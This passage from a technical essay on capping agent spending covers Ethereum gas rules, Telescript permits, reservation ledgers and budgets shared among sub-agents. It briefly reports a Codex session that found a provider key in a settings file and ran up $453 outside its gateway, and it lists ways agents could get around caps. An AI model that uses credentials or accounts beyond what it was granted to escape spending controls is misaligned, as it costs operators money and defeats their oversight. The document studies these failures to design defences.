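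If the gas runs out partway, nodes undo everything the code changed, but the sender still pays the fee. An attacker who sends an endless loop therefore pays for every step that runs. Undoing the changes protects other people's contracts. Suppose a contract pays out a withdrawal and then sets the customer's balance to zero. Without the undo rule, a customer could supply just enough gas for the first step and keep both the money and the balance.

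The gas allowance also covers any other contracts that the code calls. If a transaction starts with 1,000 gas and the first contract uses 600, then calls another that uses 300, the first has 100 left. The calling contract can cap the gas available to each call. If a called contract exceeds its cap, nodes undo its changes, but the calling contract can continue.

The white paper's example is a contract that takes the median of nine price feeds. An attacker who controls one feed could replace it with an endless loop, but would waste only the gas set aside for that feed. A host could likewise give each tool its own allowance, but that would not be enough against the padded results that Zhang and colleagues studied, because most of their cost arises in model calls made after the tool has finished.

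### The 63/64 rule

Since October 2016, a contract has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas when it calls another. A contract with 640,000 gas left keeps at least 10,000, so it still has some gas if the called contract uses up the rest.

The rule also limits how deeply calls can be nested. After 100 levels at most 21% of the original gas remains, and after 340 levels about half of one percent. Ethereum previously relied on a fixed limit of 1,024 levels, which attackers could exploit by calling a contract when the chain of calls was already almost that deep, so that the contract's next call failed. Many programmers had forgotten to check for such failures, so their contracts carried on as if a failed payment had gone through. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed the rule in *Long-term gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations to mitigate transaction spam attacks*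 and put the new practical limit at about 340 levels.

The rule makes it harder to choose a gas limit, and Bitslog's *The Dark Side of Ethereum 1/64th CALL Gas Reduction* (2021) calls the difficulty of estimating these limits a major obstacle to Ethereum's adoption. If a called contract needs 630,000 gas, its caller must have 640,000 when it makes the call, even if it never uses the other 10,000. With ten levels of calls, the first caller needs about 17% more gas than the last contract will use. A transaction may therefore fail if the sender sets its limit to the amount that an earlier, successful one consumed.

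### The 2016 attacks on underpriced operations

Gas limits protect the network only if the gas charged for each operation reflects the work it causes. In September 2016 an attacker exploited an underpriced operation, EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the length of another contract's code. It was charged at 20 gas, although a node might have to read the code from disk.

Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that a spam attack on Ethereum forced nodes to make about 50,000 disk reads for each block, the batch in which Ethereum processes transactions. Checking such a block took as long as 20 to 60 seconds. The network never stopped completely, but it produced blocks at a third to a half of its usual rate.

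*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum to Defend Against Under-Priced DoS* (2017) gives a price of about 0.42 cents for 700 gas in August 2017. At that rate, an attacker would pay only about $6 for 50,000 lookups at 20 gas each.

A second attack used an operation that deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to another account. According to *A Survey on the Security of Blockchain Systems* (2018), the operation was free, and attackers used it to create about 19 million empty accounts, which every node had to store. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) adds that the accounts slowed later transactions and node synchronisation.

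The quickest remedy was to shrink the blocks. Buterin asked the operators who assembled them to cut the gas limit per block by about two thirds, to 1.5 million. Three weeks later, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* (Swende, 2016) recommended a temporary limit of 500,000. Users were already having trouble getting their transactions into a block, and smaller blocks left less room for them.

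The lasting remedy was an increase in gas charges, which took effect in October 2016 at block 2,463,000. Buterin's proposal based the new charges on a target of reading at most 8 MB of data per block. The charge for EXTCODESIZE rose from 20 gas to 700, so a block of 5.5 million gas, the new recommended size, could hold fewer than 8,000 lookups. The charge for creating an account through the deletion operation rose from zero to at least 25,000 gas. At that rate, creating 19 million accounts would fill more than 86,000 blocks of the same size. Swende also announced a second update to remove the empty accounts.

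### Keeping prices up to date

The new prices became inaccurate because Ethereum keeps its accounts in a tree-shaped database, and each lookup needs more disk reads as the tree grows. *Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) describes a test from October 2019 in which researchers spent 10 million gas on lookups at the 700-gas price. The lookups kept Geth, a widely used node program, busy for about 38 seconds, and Parity, another node program, busy for about 50. Ethereum's *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes* also concluded that the 2016 increases had been too small.

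| Operation | Before October 2016 | From October 2016 | From December 2019 | From April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the length of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 first time, then 100 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 first time, then 100 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 first time, then 100 |

Under the 2021 prices, a transaction's first read of an item costs more than later reads of the same item, which take much less work. Developers had first considered adding a penalty whenever a lookup took a lot of work. They abandoned the idea because a node can only discover this by doing the lookup, and by then the transaction may not have enough gas left to pay. An attacker could make many small calls, each with too little gas for the penalty, and get most of the work for free. Model calls raise the same difficulty because nobody knows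 the length of a reply in advance. A reservation deals with this by setting aside the largest possible cost.

Faster software reduced execution time by a larger factor than higher gas charges did. In Swende and Szilagyi's benchmarks, 25 million gas of attack transactions took 14.3 seconds with the old charges and the old database layout. The new charges cut this to about 3.1 seconds, and a faster way of storing accounts cut it further to about 0.3 seconds.

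Raising the gas cost of operations also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Many early contracts assumed a call cost 40 gas. They would have stopped working in 2016 if Buterin's proposal hadn't also changed how nodes handle requests for too much gas. The 2019 increases did break some contracts.

In *EIP-8007*, a draft list of further changes, Silva and Dietrichs (2025) write that Ethereum's gas model still "often prices operations incorrectly". One of the listed proposals would raise the charge for a new account from 25,000 to 183,600 gas and meter permanent storage separately from computation. Another would have raised the prices of several purely computational operations, but the increases were dropped after faster node software made the existing prices adequate.

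### Telescript's permits

In the 1990s, General Magic built a system for software agents that had some of the same problems. Its agents were ordinary programs, without language models, that moved between computers to do tasks such as buying theatre tickets. A computer that accepted an agent was running a stranger's code, so the system's language, Telescript, gave every agent a permit.

In *Mobile Agent White Paper*, White (1996) explains that an agent could read its permit but not expand it. A permit could grant the right to carry out an instruction, such as creating another agent, or to use a set amount of a resource. An agent that created others could give them only powers it had itself, and had to share its allowance with them. A 1994 post in UMBC's *Info on Telescript* calls secure permits crucial to stop agents from cloning themselves until the machine crashed.

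The resource limits covered an agent's age, size and computation, which Telescript measured in "teleclicks". According to Spellbound Productions' *Back to the Future*, the system immediately destroyed an agent that tried to exceed a limit. This protected the computer but could lose whatever the agent was carrying, including the results of finished work. General Magic later withdrew Telescript from the market, so its permits never faced attacks like those on Ethereum.

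### Applying these designs to language-model agents

Ethereum, Telescript and the Unix hard limit all rely on a counter that the governed program can't edit. An agent with a command line can often change the files that configure it, so its limits have to be in software it can't change. If the agent runs as administrator, even some of the kernel's limits don't apply to it.

The agent also shouldn't be able to renew its own allowance. Telescript and Ethereum both forbid this, but the Codex session that ran up $453 drew on an account that recharged automatically from the user's card. Each recharge was like a stuck program resetting its watchdog timer, because it depended only on the agent continuing to spend.

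Prices also have to match real costs. In the earlier 200-call example, the first call reads 5,000 tokens and costs $0.015, while the last reads 403,000 and costs $1.21 without caching. A governor that counts each as one call has the same flaw as Ethereum's original pricing of EXTCODESIZE. A governor that counts money needs its price list updated when providers change their rates or the operator adds tools.

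Reserving part of the budget for the end of a run is also useful, but Ethereum's one sixty-fourth would be too small. That is about 16 cents of a $10 budget, and the last call of the fifty-call run costs 31 cents in input alone. For an agent to record what it has done before it stops, the host has to reserve enough for a call with the full context at that point.

Ethereum can safely stop a contract at any step because the contract changes only a record that the nodes control. Salesforce can do the same for its own database but can't recall a request that a customer's code has already sent to another company. Much of an agent's work consists of such requests. A host can restore the agent's files from a copy, but it can't unsend an email, and a refund needs the seller's cooperation. If the budget runs out after the agent has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the next run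 may pay the supplier again.

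## Reserving tokens before each model call

Many spending limits for agents add up the cost of each call after the reply arrives. Such a limit can block the next call, but the operator has already paid for the call that exceeded it. The run in the earlier example has cost $9.74 after 55 calls. A $10 limit of this kind allows call 56, which costs another 35 cents and brings the total to $10.08.

The overshoot is larger when several calls run at once. If ten sub-agents share the limit and each checks the total at $9.74, all ten may go ahead. At 35 cents per call, they bring the total to about $13.20 before any of them can check what the others have spent.

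Khan tested five common set-ups on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a cap of two cents. Three were agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which used their own limits on steps or turns. The other two, a cost-tracking add-on for LangGraph and a proxy called LiteLLM, tracked spending but checked the total after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. Khan's library, which checks before each call, never exceeded it. These runs used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical each time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. In 160 further runs with more varied replies, the library again never exceeded its cap.

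### Reserve, send, settle and release

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a way to check before paying. Every model call passes through a gateway, a part of the host that the agent can't bypass. The gateway handles each call in four steps:

1. It reserves the most the call could use: the number of input tokens, plus a margin for counting errors, plus the maximum number of output tokens the host will allow. If the remaining credit doesn't cover this, it refuses the call.
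2. It records that it is about to send the call, and then sends it.
3. When the reply arrives with the provider's usage figures, it replaces the reservation with the actual consumption and returns the rest to the budget. It does this even if the call failed, because a failed call can still cost money.
4. It checks the result, and any side effects, before releasing the result to the agent.

The fourth step can't recover what the call cost, but it can keep a bad result from setting off more calls.

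The gateway counts the whole context before sending it, so if a search tool pads its result with 20,000 unnecessary tokens, the next reservation rises by 20,000. The gateway may then refuse the call before the operator pays for the model to process the text. However, the token count doesn't show whether the text is padding or evidence that the task needs.

### Why spending stays under the cap

Let H be the cap, S the tokens already settled, P the tokens reserved for calls in flight, and A all the unspent credit. The ledger always satisfies

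H = S + P + A

Chen and colleagues divide A into several accounts, including one for recovering from failures, but this doesn't affect the total. Reserving q tokens moves q from A to P. If the call uses c tokens, settlement moves c from P to S and returns the other q − c to A. Neither step changes A + P + S.

The gateway refuses any reservation larger than A, so A can't become negative. If no call uses more than its reservation, settlement can't make A or P negative either. The proof that spending stays within the cap then takes two lines:

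S = H − P − A, where P ≥ 0 and A ≥ 0

Therefore S ≤ H

This is true throughout the run, however many calls are in flight. But the gateway must check the credit and deduct the reservation in one indivisible step, or two calls could reserve the same tokens.

Suppose the cap is 100,000 tokens and the run has already used 60,000. Call A needs to reserve 25,000, and call B, which starts at the same time, needs to reserve 20,000.

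| Event | Settled | In flight | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| A reserves 25,000 | 60,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| B asks for 20,000 and the gateway refuses | 60,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| A settles at 20,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| B asks again and reserves 20,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

Without reservations, both calls would have gone ahead at once, and the total could have reached 105,000 tokens. B fits exactly, but only after A has finished, so the host should make B wait instead of ending the run at the first refusal. The host could also cut B's output limit by 5,000 tokens so that both calls fit immediately, but B might then run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

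A token cap limits spending only roughly. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens cost 30 cents if they are all input and $1.50 if they are all output. The same ledger works in dollars if the gateway multiplies each part of the reservation by its price, as Khan's library does.

### When a reply never arrives

If the connection drops after the gateway sends call A, the provider may never have received the call, or may have completed it and charged for it. Chen and colleagues leave the whole reservation in flight until the gateway can establish what happened, and they forbid the host to resend the call blindly. If the gateway released the 25,000 tokens and sent A again, the provider could charge for both copies, and the total in the example could reach 110,000. Repeating a tool call could do more damage, such as paying an invoice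 twice.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that keep running across crashes and restarts. After a restart, the system may not treat the missing reply as proof that nothing happened. It may ask the outside service for a receipt if the two have agreed on a way to do so.

Holding reservations for lost calls can tie up tokens that were never used. Four lost calls of 25,000 tokens each would block the whole 100,000-token budget before the agent had done any work. For a model call with no side effects, a simpler host could count the lost reservation as fully used and reserve tokens again for a retry. The run would stay within its cap because the ledger would count both attempts at their maximum token use, but it would have fewer tokens left for its task.

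### Estimating the cost of a call

The proof holds only if the reservation is large enough. The host has the text it is about to send, but the number of tokens depends on the provider's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to OpenAI, a count of the plain text can miss tokens from message structure, tool descriptions and attached files.

Khan compares three ways of estimating the cost:

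- The simplest works from the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserves four to six times the actual cost.
- An adaptive version reserves about 2.1 times the actual cost in the median case.
- Asking the provider's tokenizer brings the reservation down to about 1.0 times the actual cost but takes roughly one to two seconds per call. Over a fifty-call run, this adds about 47 to 87 seconds.

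The simple estimator typically performs better than its average suggests. Across 5,190 calls, its average was 6.2 but its median was 2.5, so some calls with very large reservations pull the average up. Its median is only slightly worse than the adaptive version's, although Khan elsewhere reports that the adaptive version improves the median by a factor of 1.86.

The safety margin can't shrink much, however. Khan doubles the byte-based estimate for Anthropic's models, and the undoubled estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on nested tool descriptions. A Python imitation of the library with a cruder estimator overspent on two of three providers, even though it also checked before each call.

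Counting the input tokens exactly doesn't predict how long the output will be. The tokenizer method can reach 1.0 only if the unused part of the output limit is small compared with the rest of the call. Khan kept the output limit very low in some tests, at 30 tokens in one and 100 in another. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers start using its reasoning models.

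With a limit that high, the first call in the earlier example would need a reservation of 39 cents. If the model wrote 500 tokens, the call would cost 2.25 cents, about a seventeenth of the reservation. The fiftieth call would need a reservation of 68 cents, only about twice its actual cost, because by then the input makes up most of the bill.

Large reservations do little harm early in a run, since settlement returns the unused part, but near the cap they stop work that the budget could have paid for. Khan added the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 tasks and a cap of five cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18. At the average cost so far, the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks. But the library was reserving 5.6 times the actual cost, so each task needed a reservation of about one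 cent, which was more than remained.

### What a four-line counter can do

Khan's library uses Rust's ownership rules to stop a program from copying a budget or spending it twice. This made no difference in single-agent tests, where a four-line Python counter with the same estimator also exceeded the cap in 0 of 30 runs. The extra protection is meant for programs that divide a budget among several agents.

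For a single agent, the useful parts are a sound token estimate and a check before each call, and an ordinary program can include both. The counter is short partly because it takes the estimate as given.

The number of overshoots also doesn't measure whether the agent got anything done. In a comparison with a two-cent cap, the library, a Python counter and a third system called Agent Contracts each allowed one call and refused the second. With a cap of about half a cent, the library refused every call. That also counts as 0 overshoots in 30 runs, the same score that a governor would get by always refusing calls.

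### Limits on hidden reasoning

Khan excludes reasoning models from the library's guarantee, saying that providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. If so, a model could stay within its output limit and still cost more than its reservation.

OpenAI and Anthropic document a stricter limit for their current models. OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, says the output limit applies to reasoning, visible text and hidden formatting tokens together. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its limit as a hard cap on reasoning and answer combined. This limit resets with each request, which suits a gateway that reserves tokens separately for every call.

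The evidence for Google's models is weaker. The thinking level that Google recommends for Gemini 3 only guides how much the model reasons, and models may exceed the older thinking budget. The general output limit seems to include reasoning. *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a developer's report, describes a call to Gemini 2.5 Pro that stopped at that limit after 65,535 reasoning tokens and returned no answer. One report about an older model doesn't show that newer models behave the same way, so an operator would need to test the limit before relying on it.

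| Provider | Limit to use for the reservation | Controls that only guide the model | Where the provider reports reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens` | Reasoning effort | `output_tokens_details` |
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | Effort, and the older thinking budget | `thinking_tokens` |
| Google | General output limit, which appears to include reasoning | Thinking level, and the older thinking budget | `thoughtsTokenCount` |

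A gateway that bases its reservation on one of the softer controls could reserve too few tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older thinking budget as a target, and when the model reasons between tool calls, that budget can exceed the output limit for one request.

OpenAI's "pro" mode does more model work to reach one answer and bills for the combined total. Before using it, an operator should check whether the output limit covers that total or only part of it.

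The hard limit protects the budget, but a low limit makes the model more likely to run out of tokens before it answers, and a high limit makes every reservation larger.

Reasoning can also add input that the host can't easily count. Anthropic adds its own instructions to a request when the model reasons. Gemini returns encrypted records of its reasoning, which the host has to send back when it uses tools, and Google charges for them as input. GPT-5.6 models include earlier reasoning in the next context by default, without showing the customer the text. An estimate based only on the visible conversation would miss all of this. OpenAI's service for counting input accepts whole conversations, so it should give a safer figure than running a tokenizer on the visible text alone.

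### Cancelled replies and changed prices

Many hosts stream replies, receiving them piece by piece as the model writes. This lets them cut off a reply that is going wrong, but the provider may send the final usage figures only at the end. Anthropic, for example, reports the number of reasoning tokens in a streamed reply only in the stream's last update. If the host cancels before then, it may record less usage than the provider bills. The safe choice is to keep the full reservation until the bill shows a lower figure, so stopping a wasteful reply early may not free any budget immediately.

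Khan also assumes that the provider keeps the same tokenizer and prices throughout a session. If the price of output rose from $15 to $20 per million tokens and the gateway kept using the old price, a $10 cap could let through $13.33 of output. A price change doesn't affect a ledger that counts only tokens, but such a ledger doesn't guarantee a limit in dollars. A new tokenizer affects both token and dollar ledgers, because the same text may then count as more tokens than the gateway estimated.

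### When the usage report is wrong

Settlement relies on the provider's figures, which are sometimes incomplete. A developer reports in *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview* that the reasoning token count was missing when the model ran at its low thinking level. A ledger that treated the missing count as zero would settle the call for too little and release money that the provider had already charged.

Khan simulated this kind of error with 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting and a cap of two cents. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions exceeded the cap, and average spending was 14% above it. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Overshoots would probably be larger in longer runs. The two-cent cap left room for only a few calls, so the reservation for the next call soon stopped the session. With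 a cap large enough for hundreds of calls, spending could approach five times the limit if the provider reported a fifth of the true usage.

Over-reporting can also break the cap if the provider bills the inflated figure. In another forum thread titled *GPT-5.6*, a developer describes a call with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The model stopped after exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens and gave no answer, but OpenAI's usage report listed 273,250 output tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the call would cost $4.10 instead of 25 cents.

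Another user in the thread, who runs chess games between language models, found the same pattern in hundreds of calls. The count appeared to add the running total of reasoning tokens again after each block of about 512 tokens. The bill matched the inflated count, and the user calculated that about $284 of a $320 charge was excess. OpenAI's support staff asked for details and passed the reports to a specialist team.

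In that case the provider enforced the output limit correctly, but the charge still exceeded the worst-case cost that a gateway would have reserved. The proof then no longer applies. Chen and colleagues have the gateway record a breach, block further calls and end the run. This prevents more overcharging, but it ends a task whose agent did nothing wrong.

Comparing the ledger with the provider's bill can limit the damage from false reports. In Khan's simulation of a provider that reported a fifth of the true usage, a check after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over the cap from 1,000 to 593 and the average overshoot from 138% to 23%. But real billing data may arrive too late for such frequent checks. Google's account caps have a delay of ten minutes, during which an agent that makes a call every ten seconds would make 60 calls.

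## Where a cap is enforced and how sub-agents share it

Reserving credit before each call keeps a run under its cap only if every call draws on the same ledger, which is hard to arrange when a run involves several agents, programs or providers. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) relays a case from late 2025 in which two of a research system's four agents got stuck in a loop of clarifications for eleven days. The team had set no budget and learned of the problem from a $47,000 invoice. At about $180 an hour, a $500 cap would have ended the loop in under three hours, provided it counted both agents' calls together.

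An operator can put a cap in four places:

| Place | What it can count | What it misses | How spending gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Any running total the host adds to the context | Anything the host leaves out | The model ignores it |
| Agent framework | Steps, turns and tokens in its own loop | Other processes, and scripts the agent writes | Code calls the provider directly |
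| Gateway | Every request that passes through it | Which requests belong to the same run, unless they carry a label | An agent finds a provider key and uses it |
| Provider's account | Everything charged to that account | Individual runs, and other providers | An agent uses a second account |

### Telling the model its budget

A host can add the remaining budget to the context and ask the model to stay within it. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement. They cite TALE, a method for giving models token budgets, which cut token use by 68% with less than a 5% loss in accuracy. But the same research found that models often exceed a tight budget.

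Budget notices may still save money. Ye and Tan had one agent write code for 70 programming problems while another reviewed it. With budget notices, a 50,000-token cap and at most three rounds of revision, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem. Without notices or a token cap, and with up to six rounds, it used 34,606. The notices and the lower limit on rounds must account for most of the saving, though the experiment can't separate their effects. The token cap can't explain it, because the reported variance is too small for any of the 70 capped runs to have reached 50,000 tokens. The restricted pair solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the other pair. That difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

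### Limits in the agent framework

Ye and Tan also compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All eight could limit the number of iterations and the running time. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partially supported them. None had a monetary budget or a rule for dividing one among several agents, although some may have added these features since January 2026.

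LangGraph's `recursion_limit` and CrewAI's `max_iter` count steps, AutoGen's `max_turns` counts turns, and Pydantic AI's `total_tokens_limit` counts tokens. A limit on steps or turns controls spending poorly. At the prices used earlier, 25 calls cost $2.18 in uncached input if each tool result adds 2,000 tokens, and $18.38 if each adds 20,000. In one of Khan's tests, frameworks that counted steps or turns spent up to 1,395% of a half-cent target.

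A system can also have a limit but not apply it at the right time. Khan's catalogue includes a report that the token limiter in the Mastra framework didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop.

### Gateways and whole runs

A gateway that handles all model calls can meter or refuse each request, whichever framework sent it. If the operator stores the provider keys only in the gateway, an agent can't find one in a settings file, as the Codex session that spent $453 did, and use it to bypass the gateway.

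Microsoft argues that most gateways are wrong to set budgets by key, team or project, because the cost belongs to a run, which may include retries, sub-agents and services on other machines. One runaway run can therefore use up a whole team's budget, and a run that uses three keys may have three budgets.

Microsoft's TokenOps labels every call with the identity of its run and records the cost in one ledger. It may differ less from LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's gateway than Microsoft's comparison suggests. Microsoft accepts that a LiteLLM team budget can cap a loop whose calls all use the same key, and it mentions LiteLLM's "agent-session budgets" in its reference list. An operator could get a similar effect by giving each run its own key and budget. Either way, the host has to assign the label or key, because an agent that could choose a new one could also get a new budget.

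TokenOps wraps the program's connection to the model and isn't strictly a gateway, so a script that calls the provider without the wrapper bypasses it. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. At the cap, it blocks all further calls until an operator resumes the run.

Microsoft reports that, across 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that succeeded within the cap from 67% to 96%. The second measure counts an uncontrolled run as a failure if it finishes over the cap, so it doesn't show that TokenOps helped agents complete more tasks. Microsoft also doesn't report whether the cheaper answers were as good.

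Operators can combine these layers with the provider's account cap. Zhang and colleagues recommend that providers set an overall limit, operators divide it among applications and workflows, and users set tighter limits for their own tasks. Operators and users could lower the limits they inherit but not raise them.

### Few tool servers have limits of their own

Zhang and colleagues also looked for safeguards in the code of 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects them. They searched for four kinds: limits on tokens or context, controls on the rate of requests, limits on turns or tool calls, and spending budgets. Only 71 repositories, or 1.9%, contained any of them. Of those, 67 had one kind and four had two or three.

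The researchers searched for patterns in code they had collected up to March 30, 2026, so they could have missed unusual implementations. But when they manually checked a sample of 20 positive results, all were correct. They also looked more closely at 80 repositories without a match and found only general-purpose rate controls.

The scan result means that an operator who connects an agent to a typical public server has to supply the limits. A tool server is a poor place for a run-wide cap because it usually can't tell what a run has spent on model calls, and an attacker who runs a server would leave out any limit that got in the way. The scan therefore doesn't show that 98% of agents lack a budget.

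### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A parent agent that delegates work has to divide what it has left. If it has B tokens, gives its k children allowances of b₁ to bₖ, and keeps r for itself, the rule is

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ + r ≤ B

A parent with 100,000 tokens could give three children 25,000 each and keep 25,000. One child could divide its share among five sub-agents, and the whole tree would still have at most 100,000 tokens. If the host instead gave every new agent 100,000 tokens, a run like the one with 826 child tasks could use more than 82 million.

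Restarting or renaming an agent must not increase the run's budget either. Suppose a child crashes after using 24,000 of its 25,000 tokens. If its replacement starts with a fresh 25,000, each crash adds 24,000 tokens to the run's budget. A host that tracks token use by agent name has the same problem when an agent is renamed. Under the rule, the replacement gets the remaining 1,000 tokens plus whatever the parent can spare. That may be too little to finish the job, so a parent needs to hold tokens in reserve if its children are likely to fail.

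When a child finishes, the host can return the child's unused credit to the parent. The host should wait until the child's last call has settled, because otherwise the parent could spend tokens that the provider is about to charge for.

### When several agents read the same balance

Microsoft's first version of TokenOps accidentally let a run exceed its spending cap. A research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes, and each kept its own count of spending against the run's $2 cap, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into a shared ledger, so the second agent started with whatever budget the first had left.

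A shared balance can still fail when agents work at the same time, as in the earlier example of ten sub-agents that all checked the total before any of them had recorded its spending. Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents. The version without a lock exceeded its cap in all 30 trials, while three safer designs, one of them tested at two caps, never did. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent:

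| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared balance without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate allowances | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate allowances | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

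The last version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt.

The race happened on a single machine, in one program that ran all three Python sub-agents and switched to the next while the first waited for the model's reply. The lock prevents the race by making the check and the reservation a single step.

The safer versions stayed under the cap of 60 partly by refusing work. Each call cost 23 but needed a reservation of 31, so two reservations would have exceeded the cap. Dividing the budget equally was worse, because each sub-agent got 20, less than the reservation it needed, and none could start. If the locked version had made the other calls wait instead of refusing them, the first call would have settled at 23 and left 37, enough to reserve a second call.

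As in Khan's earlier test, the 30 trials were nearly identical, so they show how the race works but not how often it occurs. The unlocked version overshot only when the three calls together cost more than the cap, so a developer who tested it with a generous budget would never see the fault.

### Contracts between agents

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts attach a budget, a time limit and success conditions to each agent's task. A parent can issue contracts to its sub-agents, and the host checks that their budgets fit within the parent's. The budget can be divided equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. Unused credit returns to a common pool that agents with harder tasks can draw on.

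The design was tested on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total, but in one run an agent with a 40,000-token allowance used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two had used the 60,000 tokens left after that allowance, the run would have reached 116,000. The finding of zero violations therefore applies to the tokens the host allocated, not to the tokens the agents used.

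The overrun was possible because the monitor checks consumption after each action instead of reserving tokens beforehand.

### Budgets that a program can't copy

Khan's library uses the Rust compiler to reject certain budgeting mistakes before the program can run. In Rust, each value has one owner, and code that hands a value over can't use it again. Khan's budgets follow this rule. When a parent splits its budget, two smaller budgets with the same total replace the original, which can no longer be used. Code that tries to copy a budget, spend it twice or use it after giving it away doesn't compile. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the careless Python code, and the compiler rejected all of them.

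Separate allowances can leave credit with a sub-agent that doesn't need it, so the library also offers a shared pool, which relies on a lock at runtime. In a test with the Rig framework, four sub-agents spent four cents of a shared five-cent pool. The pool served requests in order of arrival, which used the money well but left one sub-agent with little of it. The sub-agents completed 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls.

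The compiler's guarantee covers only Rust code that uses the library within a single process. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. A Python version exists, but it can detect mistakes only at run time or with an optional code checker. Code with permission to create budgets can also create too much credit. A program that discards a budget loses whatever was left in it, which keeps spending under the cap but can end a run early.

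### Charging every parent

Agent libOS, the runtime that Zhang designed for long-running agents, counts each use of a resource against the agent responsible and every agent above it. Suppose the first agent in a run has 100,000 tokens, its child may use 40,000, and a grandchild may also use 40,000. If the grandchild uses 30,000, all three totals rise by that amount. The child and its descendants then have 10,000 left between them, no matter how many more agents the child starts or what their limits are. Linux control groups limit a tree of processes in much the same way.

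Restarting an agent doesn't let it escape the cap, because the totals above it don't reset. Agent libOS can also start a copy of an agent from a saved state. It reserves the copy's saved budget from what the current parent has available, so loading a state saved before the budget was used can't restore that budget.

Agent libOS meters tokens, tool calls, processor time, memory and data transfers, but it doesn't convert them into money. It also counts a model call and its automatic retries as one call. In Zhang's main tests, 189 counted calls involved 195 attempts to reach the provider. Those tests examined permissions, task success and recovery after crashes, but not whether a spending limit held.

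### Runs spread over many machines and providers

None of these three designs has a tested way to share a budget across many machines. Khan's library works within one process, and Agent libOS allows only one running copy to write to its database. Ye and Tan's rule applies to any arrangement of agents, but their experiments didn't test a budget spread over machines that can lose contact with each other.

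TokenOps works across processes, but its operators must choose between speed and accuracy. In strict mode, it reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a trip over the network. By default, it reads a local copy and updates the ledger after the call. If 20 machines each have a copy showing 35 cents left, and each sends a 35-cent call, the run ends $6.65 over its cap. Strict mode can also overspend unless it checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step.

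Khan outlines another approach, in which a central service lends part of the budget to each machine. The machines can then approve their own calls and report their spending later. But if a machine loses its connection, the service has no record of how much that machine spent and has to count its whole loan as spent. Suppose the service divides a $10 budget equally among ten machines and loses contact with two before they do any work. A task that needs $9 would stop at $8, even though $2 of the budget was never spent. Smaller loans would tie up less money but require more requests to the service. Khan hasn't evaluated this design.

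Account caps can't enforce a shared budget for a run that uses several providers, because no provider can see what the others have charged. A $10 cap at each of three providers allows $30 in total. An operator could limit the total to $10 by setting the caps at $4, $3 and $3, but then a task that needs $5 of one provider's model would fail with at least half the budget unspent.

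## Limits on tool calls, machines and purchases

A token ledger records only what an agent spends on model calls. The agent may also use paid tools, fill its sandbox's memory, rent machines, and buy goods or subscriptions. Spending on tokens ends when the agent stops, apart from calls already in progress. But a rented machine costs money until somebody shuts it down, and a subscription renews until somebody cancels it. A governor therefore has to record what the agent has committed to pay as well as what it has spent, and it needs a way to end those commitments without the agent's help.

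### Costs that outlast the run

The reservation ledger can include these commitments. Let H, S and P again be the cap, the amount spent and the amount reserved for calls in flight, now in dollars. If commitment number i costs pᵢ per hour and the host will end it within hᵢ hours, the run stays within its cap as long as

S + P + p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ ≤ H

Suppose an agent has $10 left and requests a machine that costs $2 an hour. The host can approve four hours and keep $2 for other work. A rental with no end time could exceed any budget, so the host has to set an end time before it sends the request. It should also record the request before sending it, because a lost reply could otherwise leave a machine running that nobody knows about. If the host labels each machine with the identity of the run, a separate cleanup program can find it after the agent has crashed.

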